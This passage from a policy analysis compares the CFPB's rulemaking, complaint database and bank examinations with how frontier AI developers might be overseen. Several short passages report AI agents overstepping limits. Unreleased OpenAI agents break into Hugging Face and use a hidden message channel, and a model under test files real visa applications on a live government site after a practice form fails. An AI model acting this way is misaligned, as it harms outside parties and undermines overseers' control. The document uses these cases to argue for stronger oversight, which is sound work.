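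Some of the planned rules would bind the bureau itself, for example by setting procedures for issuing guidance. These could restrict a future director who wants to act quickly. A legislative proposal that House Republicans released in September would go further, curbing several of the bureau's regulatory powers and making it depend on yearly appropriations (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*).

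### Could rules keep pace with AI?

The bureau took between 11 and 20 months to turn each of the six proposals in the table into a final rule, not counting the research beforehand or the time firms had to prepare. The mortgage rule took effect about 42 months after Congress ordered it. If Congress had ordered an AI safety rule when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the rule would have taken effect in May 2026 on the same timetable. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, GPT-5 and agents that could operate a computer for their users. A rule drafted for a chatbot that only answered questions could easily have left out the risks from agents.

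Legislatures are not always slower than agencies. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its effective date. Rulemaking has the advantage that an agency can revise a rule without finding a new legislative majority each time, but this helps only if the agency can revise it quickly. A federal AI law could let the regulator update technical details, such as the list of required tests, after a 30-day comment period, and reserve the full procedure for new duties. It could also shorten the five-year assessment to one year, since a test useful for one generation of models may be too easy for the next.

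Temporary rules can also help, if they actually expire. The mortgage exemption for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy was supposed to end by January 2021. The bureau had expected other lenders to take over more of the market by then, but they did not, and it extended the exemption. An AI regulator that exempted a class of models for two years would probably also be asked for more time.

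### Precise rules or broad duties?

Companies know exactly what a precise rule requires, but they can then design their business to only just meet it. After the mortgage rule, many lenders and borrowers shifted to loans just below 43 per cent, and some lenders stopped offering loans above it. AI developers would probably respond in the same way. If a regulator promised legal protection to any developer that ran three named tests, developers would run those three and have less reason to run a fourth, even if a new model had an ability that none of the three measured.

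A broad duty can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. The unfairness test would apply quite well to AI, because a bystander cannot reasonably avoid an attack carried out with a model, and the test weighs the injury against the product's benefits. But it would need new wording for catastrophic risk. A developer might accept a 1 per cent chance that its model would help someone cause a disaster, and a lawyer could argue that such a model is not "likely" to cause injury. A duty to reduce any "significant risk" of severe harm would work better.

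A broad duty has the weakness that its meaning can change with the regulator's leadership. The bureau published a policy on the word "abusive" in January 2020 and withdrew it in March 2021. It published a different one in April 2023 and withdrew that in May 2025. The statute did not change during this time. Melear supports a Republican bill that would define the word more tightly and apply it only when a company acted intentionally. An intent requirement would be a poor model for AI safety because it would exclude most of the accidents people worry about.

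Broad duties also tempt a regulator to avoid rulemaking. Between 2022 and 2024, Brown and Silberman write, the bureau issued 16 circulars describing practices it considered illegal, along with other guidance, without first asking for comments. It also brought cases against common practices that no earlier rule or court decision had identified as illegal. Brown and Silberman find this understandable, since the industry would almost certainly have challenged a formal rule in a court of its choosing. But when a company settles such a case, the settlement can set a standard for competitors that had no chance to object. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, one settlement could in effect become the rule for the whole industry.

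The mortgage law combined the two approaches, with a broad duty in the statute and precise conditions for legal protection in the rule. An AI version should make the protection expire and deny it to a developer that knew of a serious danger its tests had missed.

### What New York's office can decide by rule

New York's legislature wrote the most important numbers into the RAISE Act itself, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties. The new AI office, DIGIT, can recommend changes to the Act in its yearly reports, starting in 2028, but it cannot change these provisions by rule.

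The office has more freedom over how the Act works in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it prescribes the form of the disclosure statement and can decide which federal reporting standards are good enough to replace the state's. It could probably also clarify vague terms, for example by adopting a rule that agents that set up a hidden message channel are using "deceptive techniques". That would settle one of the doubts about whether developers must report an incident like the July 2026 break-in. The office could not drop the Act's further condition that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

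A regulator's freedom to interpret a law also depends on the courts. From 1984, federal judges followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. If Congress has clearly given the agency discretion, judges check whether the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons.

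The wording of an AI statute therefore matters more than it used to. Suppose Congress required only "adequate safeguards" against theft of a model's weights. A federal judge would decide what the phrase covers, perhaps years after the regulator had issued its rule. If Congress instead required "the safeguards that the agency specifies by rule", courts would be much less likely to overturn the agency's technical choices. A broad grant of power would still carry some risk, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency authority over questions of great economic or political importance.

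*Loper Bright* does not bind New York's courts when they interpret New York law, but those courts limit agencies in their own way. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks because the health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. A developer could use the same argument against a rule from DIGIT that set a minimum safety standard, since the legislature chose to require disclosure.

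Preemption could remove the state's power altogether, whether the legislature or DIGIT had set the requirement. After *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept a federal agency's reading of an existing law when the agency argues that the law displaces New York's. But they would have to follow a new act of Congress that clearly displaced the state's rules.

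## What can a public complaint database detect, and what would it miss in AI?

A regulator can write rules only about problems it knows of, and complaints were the bureau's cheapest way to learn about them. Complaints work best for harms that affect many people who can tell something has gone wrong. Some AI harms are like this, but complaints would give almost no warning of a rare disaster or of trouble with a model that its developer has not released.

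A complaint system can get one customer an answer, warn the regulator about a pattern, and inform the public about how firms behave. The bureau tried to do all three with one system. The evidence differs for each job, and an AI regulator could choose only some of them.

### One complaint, from submission to reply

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her ex-husband. Her credit score had fallen by about 85 points. According to ProPublica (2026), she disputed the debt twice with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big American credit reporting companies, and in June 2025 she turned to the bureau.

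A customer names the company on a form, describes the problem and picks the issue that fits it best. In 2025 the CFPB sent 90 per cent of complaints to the companies concerned, referred 3 per cent to other regulators and found 7 per cent not actionable, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the complaints it sent to companies, 97 per cent went out within a day.

The company has 15 calendar days to reply. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation and then a final response within 60 days. It can close the complaint by paying the consumer, by providing non-monetary relief such as a corrected credit report, or with only an explanation. It can also return the complaint without a full answer, for example if it suspects fraud. In 2025, 53 per cent of complaints ended with an explanation, 37 per cent with non-monetary relief and fewer than 1 per cent with money.

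All three companies told Sheppard they had verified that the debt was hers, and none addressed the documents she had sent. The bureau checks whether companies' replies are complete and on time but, unlike a British or Australian ombudsman, does not decide who is right. Sheppard sued the companies in January 2026.

Once a company confirms that the person is its customer, the bureau publishes the company's name, the product, the issue, the date, the customer's rough location and the type of response. From June 2015 until August 2026, it also published the customer's own description of the problem (the "narrative") if the customer agreed. Staff use the complaints to help decide which firms to examine or investigate.

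### Do companies take complaints seriously?

Companies reported paying $104.8 million in response to complaints in 2025, a figure the bureau did not verify. That averages about $16 per complaint, but the amount varied widely by product. They reported paying almost $60 million for complaints about bank accounts, or about $570 each, while most people who complained about credit reports asked for a correction.

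How companies respond seems to depend on whether they fear the regulator. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in customers' favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. By then the Trump administration had stopped most of the bureau's work. Equifax's rate did not fall in the same way. Days before the inauguration, it had accepted a five-year bureau order to improve its handling of disputes.

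The companies say that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to another internal channel. But Equifax also faced a surge in complaints, and its relief mostly kept pace. Comparing the three companies' relief rates is risky because this isn't a controlled experiment and the CFPB found that they had used the label "non-monetary relief" differently. Those differences are less likely to explain a collapse in one company's rate within a single year.

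### Did publication change where people borrowed?

The bureau first published mortgage complaints on 28 March 2013. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, used that date to test whether borrowers reacted. They counted yearly mortgage applications to large banks in each county from 2011 to 2015. For each bank in each county, they divided the complaints on record at publication by the mortgages the bank had made there in 2011. They compared counties where a bank had many complaints per loan with counties where it had few, after removing changes that affected the whole bank or the whole county. A local recession that hit every bank equally, for example, could not have produced their result.

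In counties where a bank's complaint rate was one standard deviation higher, it received 10.5 per cent fewer applications, and their total dollar value was 9.1 per cent lower. The drop first appeared in 2014. It was larger in counties with more high school graduates and more competition among lenders, and smaller among minority applicants. Total applications did not fall where complaints were higher, so borrowers were probably switching between large banks.

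Banks also seem to have responded. After publication, unusually high monthly complaint counts returned to normal faster than before. The loss of applications also faded over time, which is consistent with the banks improving, though borrowers may have stopped paying attention. Competitors may have followed the complaints too. Dou, Hung, She and Wang found that rival banks raised their mortgage approval rates more in places with more complaints about the large banks, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*.

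The drop in applications began before the bureau published any narratives, so it is good evidence that company names and complaint counts can influence borrowers, but it cannot show what the narratives added. Dou and Roh also caution that their results may not apply to other products, and that banks may have improved their mortgages by neglecting something else.

The complaints also gave the bureau some warning. Banks with more mortgage complaints in March 2013 faced more enforcement actions and larger settlements over the next five years. This link is partly circular, because the bureau used complaints to choose its targets. But Consumer Reports, which the bureau does not control, also gave these banks lower customer satisfaction scores.

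### Who complains, and who writes the complaint?

The number of complaints depends on how willing people are to complain as well as how often firms mistreat them. In 2025 the bureau received about 4,800 complaints per 100,000 people from Georgia and about 220 from Vermont. Georgians may well have had more trouble with their credit reports, but 22 times as much is hard to believe.

Charlotte Haendler and Rawley Heimer found that low-income and African American areas submitted as large a share of complaints as better-off areas, but that their complaints were 30 per cent less likely to end with money back. The finding comes from the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds companies treated lower-income and African-American consumers who complained to CFPB*. Because the bureau leaves the outcome to the company, using the same complaint form did not lead to equal results.

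Language models have made complaints easier to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the bureau with a statistical method that estimates the share of AI-assisted text across many complaints at once. The method flagged 1.5 per cent of the text before ChatGPT existed, which gives an idea of its error rate. The estimated share rose to 15.3 per cent by August 2023 and 17.7 per cent a year later. It was higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9 per cent, against 17.4 per cent elsewhere), so the models may be helping people who find formal letters difficult. The estimated share may have grown more slowly in the second year only because newer models write text that is harder to detect.

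AI assistance may affect a complaint's outcome as well as its wording. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, who found that AI-assisted complaints differ from others in both. If so, when a regulator ranks complaints by how persuasive they sound, the ranking will partly reflect the use of AI.

### From 350,000 complaints to 6.6 million

The bureau received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Complaints about credit reports and similar records made up 88 per cent of the 2025 total. A customer can complain about up to four companies in one submission, so fewer people complained than there were complaints.

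Complaints about credit reports and similar records rose by more than 4,200 per cent, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published on 1 December 2026. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) gives the numbers as 111,000 in 2018 and 4.8 million in 2025. The bureau sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as the GAO counted for all of 2025. The GAO's figures are lower than the bureau's, apparently because they leave out complaints that companies returned without a full answer.

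The bureau puts much of the blame on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. Some of these firms file complaints in their customers' names and hide their own role. The bureau also blames AI agents that can file complaints by themselves, and social media influencers.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many complaints are false. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints for suspected fraud, or 8 per cent of those they received, but one credit reporting company made more than 90 per cent of these returns. The figure may therefore reflect how that company screens complaints more than how much fraud there is. ProPublica reports that the bureau and a House subcommittee had earlier found the credit reporting companies' methods for spotting third parties too broad. The three companies closed 2.1 million complaints with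 non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. A company may sometimes delete an accurate entry because checking it costs more, but many of the people who got relief had probably found real mistakes.

### What the bureau changed in 2026

In February, a week after receiving a letter from the credit reporting industry's lobby group, the bureau added notices that people must click through before complaining. The notices warn that companies may ignore people who have not first disputed a credit report error with them directly. People see the notices even when they are complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*.

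In June the bureau also announced that people who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties must disclose their involvement. It was exploring a way for credit reporting companies to send back complaints from people who had not first disputed the error. It also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that had waited more than 30 days, which makes the backlog look smaller without speeding up any complaint.

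Checking identities is a sensible response to automated complaints, though National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that it will deter older and poorer people. The requirement to file a dispute before complaining is harder to defend. The consumer lawyer Chi Chi Wu points out in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number* that the law that created the bureau contains no such requirement. The bureau relies instead on the law that sets out how to dispute a credit report. It had previously said that companies could not reliably tell whether someone had already filed a dispute.

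On 14 August the bureau announced that it would stop publishing narratives and the accompanying charts. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* counts 3.84 million complaints with a published narrative, out of 17.2 million in the database. The bureau still collects complaints, sends them to companies and shares them with other agencies, and the rest of the database remains public.

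### Should a regulator publish claims it has not checked?

The CFPB defended its decision by saying that narratives are one-sided, that it cannot verify them, and that they needlessly damage companies' reputations. Lenders had made the same case. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group, complained of "little to no quality control" and asked the bureau not to publish narratives, according to JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026).

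The objection that complaints are unreliable evidence is partly right. The bureau confirmed that complainants were customers and removed duplicates, but it did not check whether their claims were true, and satisfied customers have no reason to write in. Someone who reads 50 complaints about a bank with 20 million customers learns almost nothing about its average service.

A complaint can still be a useful lead, like a tip to the police. The GAO found the data "sufficiently reliable" for describing trends in complaints, which is a more modest claim than saying the complaints are true. When the GAO asked the bureau how it maintained and analysed the data, the bureau referred it to public information. The bureau's general counsel, Victoria Dorfman, later called the GAO's concern "a non-existent issue", even though the bureau itself says the data do not reliably reflect the market.

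The bureau could investigate a random sample of 1,000 complaints, instead of verifying millions, and estimate the share with no factual basis to within about three percentage points. Publishing that figure beside the database would address the industry's objection better than removing the narratives did.

Without narratives, outsiders can see that complaints about "managing an account" have risen, but not what the bank is doing to its customers. Researchers also can't use the database to repeat the study by Liang and colleagues on new complaints. Narratives matter most for new kinds of harm, since a list of issues contains only those somebody has already thought of, so an AI regulator would need them more than the bureau did.

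### Harms that users of AI can see

Complaints could help detect harms like those alleged against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots act as companions. The service had millions of users, and parents could read the saved conversations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a sexualized relationship and responded dangerously when he talked about suicide. Other families later made similar claims.

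Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous replies to one in 10,000 of its 20 million users, and 5 per cent of the 2,000 people affected complain. The regulator would receive 100 similar complaints, enough to justify asking the company for its records without any single family having to prove that the chatbot had caused a death.

A portal would still miss many cases. Children rarely write to regulators, and people attached to a chatbot may not think it is harming them. Parents may find the conversations too late. These conversations are also far more private than a dispute over a bank fee, so a regulator would have to edit narratives heavily and should probably not publish any from children.

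The FTC already accepts complaints about chatbots, but it does not publish them individually or send them to the company for a reply. New York and California require frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them, as Morrison Foerster notes, but neither state sets a deadline for a reply. Character.AI is probably too small to count as a frontier developer. A complaint system for AI should therefore cover companies that build products on other firms' models, which the state laws leave out.

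An AI complaint database could copy the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 15-day deadline for company responses and publish how each company responds. It would also have to prepare for large numbers of automated complaints, because AI users already have the tools to file them. It should verify identities from the start and count people instead of complaints.

### Harms that begin in a laboratory

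When OpenAI agents, mostly copies of an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's customers had nothing to complain about. The earliest signs of trouble were in OpenAI's own records, and Hugging Face could report the break-in only after noticing it.

For rare disasters, a lack of complaints is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After a year without a disaster or a complaint, the regulator should lower its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent. But if a common flaw would be expected to produce 100 complaints and the regulator received none, it could be almost certain that the model did not have the flaw.

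The bureau could also rely on complaints from the first victims because the harm could often be repaired afterward. If a bank charges an illegal fee, early complaints can lead to refunds for everyone who paid it. But if the first complaint follows an attack with a biological weapon, it comes too late to help the victims.

### Reporting channels for AI

The channels that exist for AI each do part of what the bureau's system does.

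| Channel | Who can report | Must the company reply? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bureau's complaint portal | Customers of financial firms | Yes, usually within 15 days | Company, product, issue and type of response |
| State incident reports in New York and California | Developers and members of the public | No | Yearly anonymized information |
| Internal channel under California's SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Yes, with monthly updates | Nothing |
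| AI Incident Database | Anyone | No | Most of what the editors accept |

In New York and California, a member of the public who reports a critical safety incident must give the date, describe the incident briefly, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An outsider will rarely know about internal use, and a parent reporting a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would struggle to meet the narrow legal definition. Both states must review developers' reports but not the public's. These channels can warn a regulator, but the person who reports may never hear back.

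The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a news report as evidence, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically. Both can help researchers find the same failure at several companies. But they depend on journalists hearing about events, so they mostly miss those that developers keep to themselves. The number of recorded incidents also rises when newspapers cover AI more.

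Employees are the most promising source of information about dangers that customers cannot see. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel where employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report concerns. The company must give these employees monthly updates on its investigation. They can also report to the state attorney general, and the company may not punish them for reporting if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act adds no such protection to New York's whistleblower portal. The EU AI Office has run a confidential online reporting channel since November 2025.

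An engineer who noticed AI agents using a hidden message channel could report it before the agents attacked anyone. But she might not think it dangerous enough to qualify for whistleblower protection, and if only 20 people had access to the records, her employer could probably guess who reported it. The state would need those records to check whether she was right, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets it send in an examiner.

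## How do supervisory examinations work, and could they be used on AI developers?

An examination lets a regulator inspect a company's own records without waiting for a complaint or a whistleblower. The bureau has this power over many banks and lenders, but no American agency has it over AI developers. Examinations have a mixed record in finance. Bureau oversight seems to have improved how banks treated borrowers who fell behind, but federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its staff opened accounts that customers had not requested.

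### Whom the bureau can examine

The bureau examines banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, along with their affiliates. The regulators that supervise solvency examine smaller banks, though the bureau can send its own examiners to some of those examinations.

The U.S. Code's *Supervision of nondepository covered persons* (2024) sets the rules for other companies. The bureau can examine mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In other markets, such as debt collection, it can examine "larger participants" once it has defined them in a rule. It can also designate a single company for supervision if complaints or other information give it reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct puts consumers at risk, but it must first notify the company and let it respond.

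The bureau has authority over contractors that work for these companies, and it can require a company to create records it does not already keep. Both powers would be useful in AI, where a developer may rent its computers from another firm and may not log everything its internal agents do.

Under the Code, examiners check whether a firm obeys the law, learn about its activities and compliance systems, and look for risks to consumers and markets. Because looking for risks is a separate purpose, they can ask about a practice before anyone has decided whether it is illegal.

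### An examination from start to finish

Each year the bureau chooses which firms to examine and leaves many out. It has to consider a company's size, the volume of its transactions, the risks of its products and how closely the states already supervise it.

According to the CFPB's *Supervision and Examination Process* (2017), a chapter of the manual for examiners, the examination team starts with what it can find without asking the company, such as complaints, other agencies' reports and newspaper articles. About 60 days before most full examinations, the examiner in charge contacts the company's managers. The team then sends them a tailored list of the documents and data it needs.

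If the company collects mortgage payments, the examiners might ask for its fee schedule, its staff training materials and a list of borrowers who fell behind in the past year. They could then recalculate what some of those borrowers owed, which is known as transaction testing. They also interview employees and watch them work.

Much of the examination concerns the company's compliance system. Examiners look at what the board knows, how the company trains its staff, whether its internal audits cover the main risks and how it handles complaints. For each violation they consider its root cause, how badly it hurt people, how long it lasted and how many people it affected.

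The company then gets a rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). If the rating is 3 or worse, the examiners must meet the company's board, so senior executives can't keep bad news from the directors. If the company is a bank, its solvency regulator has at least 30 days to comment on the draft report.

Examiners list serious problems in the report as "matters requiring attention", each with a deadline. The company usually has 30 to 90 days to reply in writing, though it can ask for longer. Examiners may accept the company's documents as proof that it has fixed the problem, or go back and check.

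This follow-up was weaker than the bureau's statistics suggested. The bureau reported that companies had resolved 96 per cent of these matters on time in fiscal year 2016. But *The Bureau Can Improve Its Follow-Up Process for Matters Requiring Attention* (2019), a report by the inspector general who audits the bureau and the Federal Reserve, found that "resolved" included problems that companies were still working on and fixes that nobody had verified. An employee in one region said examiners often returned to find the work incomplete. The bureau accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

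Examiners can also refer a violation to the bureau's enforcement lawyers. In a guide for newly supervised firms, the CFPB (2026) says that most supervisory work does not lead to a referral. Most companies prefer to avoid one because enforcement orders, unlike examination reports, are public.

### Why the findings stay secret

Secret bank examinations date from a time when bank runs were common. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* traces the practice to the fear that bad news from an examiner would start a panic. That fear has little to do with consumer protection, since overcharging customers for late payments rarely causes a bank run.

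A better reason for confidentiality is that examiners depend on managers to explain what the records mean, and managers will say less if their words may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In work published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the economist Edward Simpson Prescott points out that a supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank and must rely partly on what the bank provides. If the supervisor publishes its findings, a bank that admits a problem has to deal with the public as well as the supervisor, which gives it another reason to hide the problem.

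Because ratings are secret, customers can't use them to avoid a company rated 4, and outsiders can't tell whether the examiners are any good. Tahyar (2019), a lawyer for banks, told a Senate committee that confidentiality can shield supervisors from accountability. Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* calls the legal basis for the secrecy flawed and urges regulators and Congress to loosen the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) proposes publishing specific parts of the ratings. Even the GAO, Congress's auditor, got no answer when it asked the bureau about supervision trends for a December 2026 report.

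The bureau's anonymous summaries were a compromise that works when each summary could describe any of several hundred lenders. With only five frontier developers, journalists would probably identify the company within a day. An AI regulator would therefore have to choose more openly between naming a company and saying nothing. It could publish the overall rating and keep the interviews and technical detail confidential so managers could still speak freely.

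### Did supervision change what banks did?

The best study of the bureau's oversight, *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, 2021), compared banks above and below the $10 billion asset threshold, before and after the bureau opened in July 2011. It included only banks with $1 billion to $25 billion in assets, so that the two groups would be reasonably similar. Of these, 48 came under the bureau's oversight and 532 did not.

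The supervised banks' total mortgage lending hardly changed relative to the others. But they made fewer loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mostly go to first-time buyers and people with lower incomes. Their share of these loans within the sample fell by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points, a drop of 10 to 15 per cent. Instead, they made more very large mortgages, usually to affluent borrowers with good credit. After the 2016 election, when the bureau became less aggressive, some of the FHA lending came back.

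Borrowers who already had FHA loans seem to have benefited. Those 60 days behind with a supervised bank became 16 per cent more likely to avoid falling 90 days behind. The banks may have contacted them sooner, or may have changed the terms of their loans, as the Philadelphia Fed's *When Regulatory Oversight Tightens, Do Mortgages Become Scarcer for Riskier Borrowers?* suggests. Supervised banks' borrowers were no less likely to miss payments in the first place, so the improvement probably came from how the banks handled late payers rather than from choosing safer customers.

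Other rules that also began at $10 billion might have caused the change, but the researchers found no similar shift in lending to small businesses, which the bureau did not oversee in these years. The effects of examinations and enforcement are harder to separate, because the same banks became subject to both at once. A bank may have improved its service because an examiner told it to, or because its managers had read about another bank's fine. The study also excludes the giant banks, which are the closest equivalent to the leading AI developers.

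Some firms arranged their business to avoid the bureau's examinations. Small banking groups moved FHA lending out of subsidiaries that the bureau could examine and into banks that it could not, and by 2016 an unusual number of banks had assets just below the $10 billion threshold. AI developers could similarly move risky experiments to an affiliate or stop a training run just short of the legal threshold. A power like the bureau's to designate a single risky company for supervision would help an AI oversight body respond to both tactics.

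### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo set its branch staff high sales targets, and thousands of employees met them by opening accounts and credit cards without telling the customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could examine the bank from July 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, already had examiners working permanently at the bank. Both agencies had the legal right to see the bank's account records, sales targets and internal complaints.

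In January 2010, OCC examiners already knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. According to the agency's 2017 review, they raised the matter with the head of the branch network, who replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The review found no record that anyone had tested this explanation.

The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practice in December 2013, after interviewing dozens of current and former employees. The bureau's director later told the Senate that whistleblowers had contacted the bureau in mid-2013. The city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, and in June the OCC privately sent the bank five "matters requiring attention." In September 2016, 33 months after the article, the bureau fined the bank $100 million. The OCC and Los Angeles collected another $85 million. By then the bank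 had fired about 5,300 people over the practice.

The bank's records contained the evidence all along. Consultants working for the bank eventually searched about 93 million accounts for signs such as money that moved into a new account and straight back out. They found about 2.1 million suspect accounts, roughly one in 44, and the bank later raised its estimate to 3.5 million. At the lower figure, a random sample of 150 accounts would have contained about three suspect ones. But an examiner would have had to phone the customers to find out which accounts were false, because a false account looks much like a real one that nobody uses.

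The Wells Fargo case suggests that giving examiners access to AI developers would not be enough. The bank's examiners had plenty of access, but they accepted a manager's explanation when they could have checked it. Reporters and employees who were willing to talk did more than the examiners to expose the bank's practice of opening accounts without customers' permission.

### The humility pledge

In November 2025 the CFPB announced that its examiners would read a "humility pledge" to each company before an examination. It promised advance notice, narrower requests for data and visits shorter than the usual eight weeks. It also said it would encourage companies to report their own violations and, where feasible, resolve problems through supervision instead of enforcement.

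Companies had complained about examinations almost since the bureau opened. Fuster and colleagues cite a 2013 protest from the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, which called the process "confusing, unnecessarily duplicative, inconsistent, and open-ended". The Chamber also objected to enforcement lawyers joining examinations, and the bureau stopped sending them later that year. That objection was fair, since a manager is unlikely to speak frankly to someone who may soon sue her employer.

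Some of the pledge repeated the 2017 manual, which told examiners to give about 60 days' notice and to ask only for relevant items. The larger change was that examiners' findings would now focus on patterns of violations with "tangible and identifiable consumer harm", in markets the bureau had made a priority. The CFPB's *Supervision Overview* lists these priorities, including fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. The pledge also invites companies to tell senior officials, including Mark Paoletta, who later became acting director, if examiners break its promises.

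Congress made detecting risks one of the purposes of examinations, and looking only for identifiable harm is a poor way to do that. At Wells Fargo in 2012, an examiner could have identified the victims only by first asking for a broad set of account data, the kind of request the pledge discourages. The official steps of an examination have barely changed. The CFPB's *Supervision and Examination Manual* (2026) opens with the pledge, but its chapter on the examination process dates from 2019. However, the bureau now conducts far fewer examinations, having closed 83 per cent of those that were under way when its priorities changed.

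### What an examiner would ask an AI developer

An examiner needs a standard for judging a company's conduct. For frontier developers, the obvious one is the safety framework that California requires each large developer to publish, as New York will from January. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on these frameworks in American states and abroad, so a federal examiner could probably use them too.

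An AI examination could cover four areas.

| Area | What the examiner asks for | What the examiner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Logs of large training runs, safety tests done along the way, and incidents | Whether staff ran the tests when the framework said they would, and what they did about bad results |
| Internal use | A list of unreleased models in use, what each can access, and which safeguards are off | A sample of the agents' activity logs |
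| Security | Who can copy the model's weights, past intrusions, and reports from hired hackers | Whether people who changed jobs still have access |
| Safety framework | Test results, approvals and board papers for recent models | Whether the required steps came before the release or after it |

The last check most resembles recalculating a borrower's fees. Suppose a framework says that the company will test every model for help with biological weapons before employees start using it. The examiner picks three recent models and compares the date of each test with the date when employees first had access. If one test came two weeks late, she can see that without knowing how dangerous the models are.

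An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows what an examiner could add to a company's own report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

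An examiner would want to know when staff first noticed the May applications and, if it was before August, why the model could still reach the live website. She would also ask what other forms and websites the model had used. The bureau's four questions about a violation fit the case well. The harm was slight, but the problem recurred over several months, and its root cause may have affected other tests. But the incident would barely count under the humility pledge's standard, because it had no identifiable victim.

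A White House task force said in October that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The practices could give an examiner a second standard, but they are no use against a company that declines to follow them.

After the visit, the examiner could issue a rating and a list of problems to fix, as the bureau does. The deadlines would have to be shorter than the bureau's, because a developer may release its next model within 90 days and could replace the faulty one before it had to fix anything. If the developer did nothing, the examiner could refer the case to the attorney general.

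### Do New York and the EU have this power?

New York's AI office, DIGIT, cannot examine developers, although it sits inside a department that examines banks. State bank examiners are at least learning about AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions and document lists in September for inspecting how banks use AI. But checking how a bank uses someone else's chatbot requires much less expertise than checking how a developer trained it.

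The RAISE Act 2.0, a New York bill, would go much further. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), state-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including those that had not yet released a product. These developers would also have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

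Licensed private examiners would spare the state from hiring a large staff. But if a developer can choose and pay its examiner, the examiner has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. The state could avoid this by assigning the examiners itself and paying them from its levy.

The EU's AI Office comes closer to having the power to examine developers, since it can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not provide for regular visits or staff interviews. The office can therefore inspect a model quite thoroughly once it has a reason to, but it may not learn about bad practices inside the company that would justify an inspection.

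### No settled way to measure danger

Nobody can calculate how dangerous an AI model is as confidently as bank examiners can calculate what a borrower should have paid. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a result may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

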